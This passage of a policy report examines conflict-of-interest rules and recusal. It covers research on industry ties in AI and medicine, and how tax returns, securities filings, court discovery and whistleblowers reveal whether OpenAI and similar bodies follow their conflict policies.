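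Theft and other unauthorised use of a charity's assets are more direct measures of harm. US charities must publicly report significant cases they discover. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) used these reports to study 1,528 charities from 2008 to 2012. It examined eleven measures of governance together, which helps to separate their effects. If charities with a conflict policy also tend to have good auditors, for example, researchers who looked only at the policy might credit it with the auditors' effect.

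Even this design can't prove that good governance prevents losses. Careful directors may adopt more policies and also hire more honest staff, in which case the charity would have lost little money even without the policies. The design could also understate the benefit of good governance, because a careless charity that never notices missing money may have a cleaner record than a well-run one that finds and reports theft.

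Research on listed companies faces the same difficulty, although SEC rules make many of their insider deals public. If companies with many such deals had lower share prices, the deals might have cost shareholders money, or poor management might have caused both the deals and the low prices. A better test would compare organisations before and after a law required all of them to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, as New York's nonprofit law does. Careless boards would have to adopt one too, so the test would better isolate the policy's effect.

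Ostrower, who led the survey, accepts in *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* (2014) that there is good reason to worry about how boards perform, but she argues that nobody has proposed a better way to hold nonprofits to account. This is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon recusal because boards often do it badly.

### Industry ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Another 16 did not publish enough information to be classified, so the true share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

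When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and funding received as a student, 32 of 33 professors had some financial tie. This measure is very broad because it treats an old internship like a current grant. The sample was also small and came from four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that ties were common but did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions.

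Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used a much larger sample in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examining 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. At least one author came from industry on 28% of the papers, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require papers to include a conflict-of-interest statement.

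In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted funding instead of jobs and found that companies had funded about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The figure is lower partly because it includes only funding recorded by Scopus, a database of research papers, mainly from the acknowledgements. Authors sometimes forget to mention a funder, and free computing or access to a model may not appear.

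Industry-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. The difference does not show that industry funding makes papers more influential, because companies may fund the best researchers, and they also release software that many other researchers use and cite.

The best study of whether researchers disclose their ties covers social media research, though several of the companies involved also build AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records to find which of 295 papers in leading journals had authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but readers could identify one from only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared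 no competing interests, 42% had a tie that Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought the authors should have disclosed.

Some of these authors may have disagreed about what the rules covered, since the most common tie was a past collaboration with a company's employee, which a researcher might not see as a conflict. But authors were no better at disclosing funding or jobs, so confusion about collaborations can't explain all the omissions. The real number of ties is probably higher, because when the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, public records included only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor.

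The study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues also includes rare data on recusal. Journals expect editors to withdraw when a recent co-author submits a paper, but editors with industry ties handled papers by current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases. The study found no independent editor who did so. The number of cases was small, and the true rate for editors with industry ties could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Still, the result shows that a recusal rule can fail at respected journals if nobody checks editors' ties to authors.

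Industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. Companies might prefer studies of users' behaviour to studies of the companies' own products. They could have steered researchers towards that topic or supported people who already worked on it. Either way, no single paper's disclosure would reveal the pattern.

Some AI researchers now disclose much more. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist covering funding, free computing, model access, past jobs, investments and relatives who work for interested companies. Its authors even disclosed that a Swiss research grant paid about $70 in model usage charges. A checklist like this makes it harder to stay silent, much like the voluntary disclosure in Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment.

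Better disclosure would help researchers measure sponsorship bias, even if most readers ignored it. Cochrane could measure this bias in medicine only because medical researchers usually name their funders. Until AI researchers do the same, nobody can compare industry-funded and independent AI research as well.

### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

The medical findings on sponsorship probably apply broadly to AI, because a company that pays for a study has similar reasons to prefer a favourable comparison whether it sells drugs or models. But there is no reason to expect the same 27% difference. Drug trials often measure similar outcomes in similar patients, while tests of AI models vary widely and labs replace the models within months.

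AI research can be easier to check than drug research, because once a lab releases a model, other researchers can often repeat a test for far less than the cost of a drug trial. They can't do this with an unreleased model or a lab's internal records, so bias matters most in the work of evaluators who have access to them.

The experiments on disclosure suggest that evaluators should avoid conflicts where they can, as METR does by refusing labs' money. That may be easier for university researchers, since public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied. But an evaluator that depends on a lab for access is more like the advisers in the experiments who could not refuse their conflict, and disclosure made those advisers' advice worse.

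The comparison isn't exact, because those advisers were anonymous, whereas an evaluator has a reputation to protect and expert readers who can question its methods. These pressures could deter biased reports, a little like Church and Kuang's fines, but only if readers can see enough of the evidence to spot bias.

Large equity stakes are harder to compare with the sums in the experiments. In Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it. An AI researcher who gives up her shares in a lab could lose millions. Some people would still sell, as METR's founder did, but the evidence on doctors' payments suggests that an organisation should not rely on disclosure to persuade them. If a researcher's stake is large, the organisation should either require her to sell it or keep her out of the affected work.

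The charity studies have a similar limit, because an AI research body may have few prices to compare with what a lab charges it. Recusal still removes the person with the strongest reason to accept a bad deal, but without those comparisons the remaining board members may not recognise that a deal is bad.

Strict recusal rules can also leave too few experts to do the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media researchers with six or more papers in leading journals almost always had industry ties. If AI is similar, an old tie such as an internship ten years ago should usually require disclosure but not recusal.

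## Why is it hard to check from outside whether a policy is followed?

A recusal rule does little if nobody checks that people follow it, and in most AI research bodies only insiders can check. Outsiders may know that a conflict-of-interest policy exists, but not what interests people have declared under it or how the board dealt with those interests. At OpenAI even the text of the policy is private, although the organisation once offered it to anyone who asked.

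### How OpenAI's policy became private

The IRS asks charities on Form 990 whether and how they make their conflict-of-interest policy available to the public. OpenAI's nonprofit answered "Documents available upon request" for 2020, according to the charity-data site Siviq, and gave the same answer for 2021. For 2024, it answered "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

US law requires charities to show the public their recent tax returns and their application for tax exemption, but not their current conflict policy. In January 2024 the magazine Wired reported that it had asked OpenAI for internal documents and received only a limited financial statement. OpenAI replied that it followed industry standards and had stopped distributing other internal documents in 2022. The industry standard is less clear than OpenAI suggested, because METR's website links to its full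 policy while Apollo Research and Coefficient Giving publish only summaries.

OpenAI's rules seem to have become stricter as they became harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI said that in 2021 the nonprofit's secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. By the 2024 return, they also had to complete a conflicts disclosure form every year, and an audit committee oversaw the policy. If the reminder was the main safeguard until then, that may help explain why some directors knew so little about Sam Altman's investments when they dismissed him.

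On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for all current and previous conflict-of-interest policies for OpenAI's directors and officers, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee, and a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or similar officer. Comer was investigating whether executives could use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of companies they partly owned. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Altman had to testify, but the letter did not ask him to.

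Comer was right to ask for old versions of OpenAI's policy, because a deal from 2022 has to be judged by the rules in force that year. He set a deadline of 22 May. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered in private. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that monitors OpenAI's promises, noted in September that the company had still not disclosed the details of its policy, and no version seems to have become public since.

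Even congressional investigators can miss what is in tax filings. Comer's letter repeated a press report that OpenAI had disclosed no details about the audit committee, but OpenAI had described the committee's role in the tax return it signed six months earlier.

### What an outsider would need to know

To check whether an organisation follows its policy, an outsider needs to know that the policy exists, what it requires, what interests people declared, and what the board did about them. Suppose a charity's treasurer owns 8% of its computing supplier. The charity can truthfully report that it has a policy even if the policy ignores stakes below 10%. If the policy is public and covers his stake, outsiders still can't tell whether he declared it. If a public register shows that he did, he may still have negotiated the supplier's contract before leaving the room for the vote.

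Outsiders can rarely confirm whether OpenAI follows its policies. The coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, usually because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated compliance with the promise on conflict policies and independent committees "uncertain". The reviewers are lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, so they had strong reason to look hard for evidence.

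### What tax returns reveal

The easiest way to learn whether a US charity has a conflict-of-interest policy is to read its Form 990, the annual return it files with the IRS. The IRS also asks whether directors and officers must disclose their interests every year and whether the charity enforces the policy. OpenAI answered yes to both for 2024. These answers deserve more weight than a press release because an audit committee of independent directors approved the return and Altman signed it under penalty of perjury. But Altman is also the officer with the largest known conflicts, and OpenAI did not have to show anyone the disclosure forms.

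A yes on a tax return can also mislead readers who don't see the explanation that goes with it. OpenAI told the IRS that it had followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies. Later in the same return, it explained that it had no written joint venture policy for the companies it controlled but had taken other steps to protect its tax exemption. The two answers may be compatible if OpenAI had some other written procedure.

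Charities report deals with insiders on Schedule L, an attachment to Form 990. Under the IRS's instructions, a charity must generally report its business with an insider if the year's payments exceed $100,000. It must also report any single deal worth more than $10,000 or 1% of its revenue, whichever is greater. If a charity with revenue of $5 million gave a director's company one contract a year, it could leave out a $40,000 contract but would have to report a $60,000 one. Loans to insiders must generally be reported whatever their size.

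A charity must report a deal with a director's company on Schedule L only if insiders and their relatives control more than 35% of the company. It could therefore leave out a purchase from a company in which its chairman owned a third. For deals it does report, the charity must name the insider and give the amount, and for loans it must also say whether the board approved them. It does not have to show competing quotes or say who took part in the negotiation.

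A bigger gap for OpenAI is that the tax return's questions about business deals with insiders cover the nonprofit but not the company it controls. OpenAI made agreements with Reddit and Helion in 2024, when Altman had large stakes in both. The nonprofit still answered no to all of these questions for that year. Those answers can be correct if only the company signed the agreements, but anyone who relied on the tax return would not have known about either deal.

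The nonprofit also answered no on its IRS return when asked whether any of its directors or officers had business relationships with each other. Greg Brockman owned part of Altman's family office, but the return lists him as a former director, so the question probably did not cover him.

Tax returns also arrive late. OpenAI signed its 2023 return on 13 November 2024, almost a year after the board dismissed Altman, and its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, 18 months after it announced the Reddit deal.

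### Securities filings and redacted contracts

Listed companies must disclose many of their insider deals and describe how they approve them. Stock exchange rules also require them to publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, and to announce within four business days if they waive it for a director or executive officer. A listing would force OpenAI to publish at least some of its rules. But if the code lets the board approve a conflicted deal, the approval doesn't require a waiver, so the company doesn't have to make the four-day announcement.

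Before a company lists, it can keep its draft prospectus confidential while the SEC reviews it. OpenAI filed its draft this way in June 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026). Regulators can therefore examine its finances long before investors can (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). The company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Because OpenAI has put off its listing, outsiders still have only the figures that reporters obtained.

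A company that goes public must also attach its most important contracts to its filings as exhibits, including many contracts with directors and major shareholders. The exhibits show what the parties agreed, but the company can redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission first to do this, though SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

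Anthropic, which has published a draft prospectus, can use this rule for its exhibits. If it redacted the prices in a computing contract with one of its investors, readers might learn how long the contract lasted and who could end it. But they could not compare the price with a rival's offer, so they could not judge whether the investor got a favour. Even an unredacted contract would not show who negotiated it for Anthropic or who stayed out of the vote.

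### What state regulators hold

Charities registered in California send the state an annual renewal form with a copy of their Form 990. On the renewal form, they must report any financial transaction with a director or with a business in which a director has a financial interest. This requirement doesn't have Schedule L's 35% threshold, so it can reveal deals that Schedule L misses. But like Schedule L, it covers only the charity's own transactions, not those of a company the charity controls.

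Letters to a regulator can reveal more than forms. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that, during the restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers told the Attorney General that many potential investors had declined to join funding rounds because of the company's unusual structure. Bloomberg had earlier reported that one of those rounds was oversubscribed. Both statements can be true, since investors can offer more money than a company seeks even if others stay away. But a reader needs both to judge how badly OpenAI needed to change its structure.

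Outsiders cannot count on seeing exchanges between a lab's leaders and the officials who oversee it. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often OpenAI's leaders meet California's Attorney General or what they discuss.

### Courts, whistleblowers and the press

Only a lawsuit or an insider is likely to reveal what happened inside a boardroom. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can question witnesses under oath and demand documents from the other, such as the policy, the declarations and the minutes. The public's best account so far of Altman's recusals came from *Musk v. Altman*.

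But discovery depends on a plaintiff who has the right to sue and can afford to. Elon Musk could pay for a case that most donors could not. The lawyers also choose which documents to use at trial, and a judge can keep others sealed. A congressional committee can demand documents without a lawsuit by following a letter like Comer's with a subpoena, but it can decide not to publish what it receives.

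An employee can reveal a conflict much sooner, but may lose her job for it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in October 2026, after safety researchers were fired, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the risks of letting labs regulate themselves. These disputes concern safety, and a dismissal does not by itself prove retaliation. Still, an employee who has seen critics lose their jobs has a reason to keep quiet about her chief executive's investments.

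Journalists and campaigners have to piece together evidence from different sources. Two nonprofit watchdogs compiled *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025 from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025). They did not have the list of Altman's holdings that Musk's lawyers showed in court 11 months later. Reports based on insiders' accounts also depend on who is willing to talk, and people who leak often have a side in the dispute.

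The table compares what each source can reveal.

| Source | That a policy exists | What it requires | Interests | What the board did | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Yes | Brief description | No | Yes-or-no answers about procedure | Up to 11 months after the year ends |
| Schedule L | No | No | Those behind reportable deals | Whether it approved loans | Same as Form 990 |
| Securities filings | Yes | Code of conduct and a summary of approval rules | Those behind reportable deals | Sometimes | Until the company lists, then about a year |
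| Contract exhibits | No | No | Sometimes | Terms it agreed to, with redactions | Weeks to months |
| State charity files | Sometimes | Sometimes | Those behind reported deals | Sometimes, if it sought approval | Months to years |
| Court discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often years |
| Whistleblowers and the press | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Days to never |

### What the public knew about Helion, and when

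OpenAI's dealings with Helion, the fusion company in which Altman owns about a third, show how slowly this information emerges.

| Event | When it happened | When and how the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Altman led a $500 million funding round in Helion | 2021 | 2021, from Helion's announcement |
| He asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion | Late 2022 | May 2026, from his testimony |
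| He recused himself from the final decision on an agreement | 2024 | May 2026, from his testimony |
| He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million | By April 2026 | April 2026, from The Wall Street Journal |
| Others approved the signed agreements | 2024 and March 2026 | Names and reasons still not public |

In 2022 outsiders could easily predict a conflict, because Altman was known to run OpenAI and own much of Helion. But they had no way to know that he had already suggested a deal to the board, which he confirmed in court about three and a half years later.

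Such delays can also protect insiders from lawsuits. Under California's time limits, most people who learned of a charity's unreported deal after three and a half years would be too late to sue, although the Attorney General would still have time.

Even after the trial, outsiders can't tell whether Altman followed OpenAI's policy, because they can't compare his testimony with the policy itself. He testified that his recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. He complied if the policy required only that, but broke it if it also barred executives from proposing deals with their own companies.

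### Good reasons for keeping some things private

Some secrecy protects people who have done nothing wrong. A declaration of interests can reveal a spouse's salary, a brother's debts or an investment in a company that treats a relative's illness. If a research body published all this, some good candidates would refuse to join its board, and others might declare less. Coefficient Giving's promise never to hold excessive disclosure against its staff would protect them less if their lists of friends and former partners were public.

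Protecting trade secrets is another good reason for a lab to keep records of its deals private. If a lab published what it pays one computing supplier, other suppliers would know how much they could charge. A record of rejected deals could also reveal a product the lab still hopes to build.

Directors also need some privacy to speak frankly. A director who thinks the chief executive's company is a bad investment may say so in a closed meeting, but not in minutes that the chief executive's business partners will read. The OpenAI employees who avoided the internal channel about Helion had a similar worry. If an organisation published every discussion, people would probably write less down, leaving later investigators with fewer records.

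None of these reasons applies to the policy itself, which contains general rules and should contain no prices, names or family details. Directors and executives are best placed to exploit gaps in the policy, for example by keeping a stake just below a threshold, and they already have the text. The risk that publication would help people exploit those gaps is therefore a weak reason to withhold it.

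### What would make a policy easier to check

OpenAI could publish its policy with almost no effort. This would show only what the rules are, but outsiders could then judge any conduct that later came to light against them. OpenAI should also publish old versions with their dates, because otherwise it could tighten a rule after a scandal and readers would not know which version had applied. If the policy requires executives to withdraw before negotiations start, employees could also point to the published rule when a boss ignores it.

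A public register of interests would have greater drawbacks, mainly a loss of privacy. The body could limit that loss by listing the company and a broad range of value, such as "over $1 million", and leaving out interests unrelated to its work. A register would prove what people had declared, though they might have left something out. Outsiders could look for omissions by comparing it with company records and court documents, much as Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared researchers' declarations with public records. A journalist who found a missing stake could then show that someone had broken the rule.

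A register would still be difficult to apply to someone like Altman, who has stakes in hundreds of start-ups. If OpenAI listed only those it was negotiating with, it would reveal confidential talks. It could instead give the full list to the directors who review conflicts and publish each relevant stake when a deal is signed or the talks end. That would have made public his proposal that OpenAI buy the rocket maker Stoke Space, even though no deal followed.

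An organisation could also publish yearly figures on how it used its policy. It might report, for example, that people declared 30 conflicts, and that directors or executives withdrew from 12 decisions on deals, of which the board approved nine and rejected three. Compiling this would take a few days of staff time if the minutes were in order. Readers could then see that people used the policy and that the board sometimes rejected deals.

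The figures would need clear definitions. If "withdrew" meant only leaving before the vote, an executive could negotiate the whole deal and still count as properly recused. The figures also wouldn't show whether the prices were fair. A year with no rejections might mean that the board approved everything, or that staff had dropped the weak proposals early. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to describe, in its first annual report on its mission, when directors' duties to the nonprofit and the company conflicted and what the directors decided. It also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer and which company directors OpenAI considers independent.

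An outside review of the board's minutes would provide much better evidence, because someone without a stake could compare the policy, the declarations and the decisions. Suppose an organisation made 40 insider deals in a year and four broke its policy. A reviewer who checked ten at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all four. At five hours per deal and $500 an hour, checking ten would cost $25,000 and checking all 40 would cost $100,000. For a lab whose insider deals run to millions of dollars, the full review would be worth the extra $75,000.

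The reviewer should read the minutes and also check the organisation's payments against the list of companies in which its directors and executives have declared an interest, because a deal that nobody took to the board would not appear in the minutes. Directors without conflicts should hire her, and her contract should let her publish her conclusions even if the organisation redacts the prices. As with embedded evaluators, readers would need to know what she asked to see but did not get.

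Regular reports to an attorney general would cost the public more, because state lawyers would have to read them. But an attorney general can demand the original documents and go to court, which no private reviewer can do. Confidential reports would also let an organisation disclose prices and family interests without publishing them.

Such reports would satisfy the regulator but give the public nothing to check. They also depend on how candid the body is, as California's allegations about OpenAI's subpoena responses suggest. An attorney general could make the system more credible by publishing a short annual statement of what kinds of records the office had examined, which records it had requested but not received, and whether it had found a breach.
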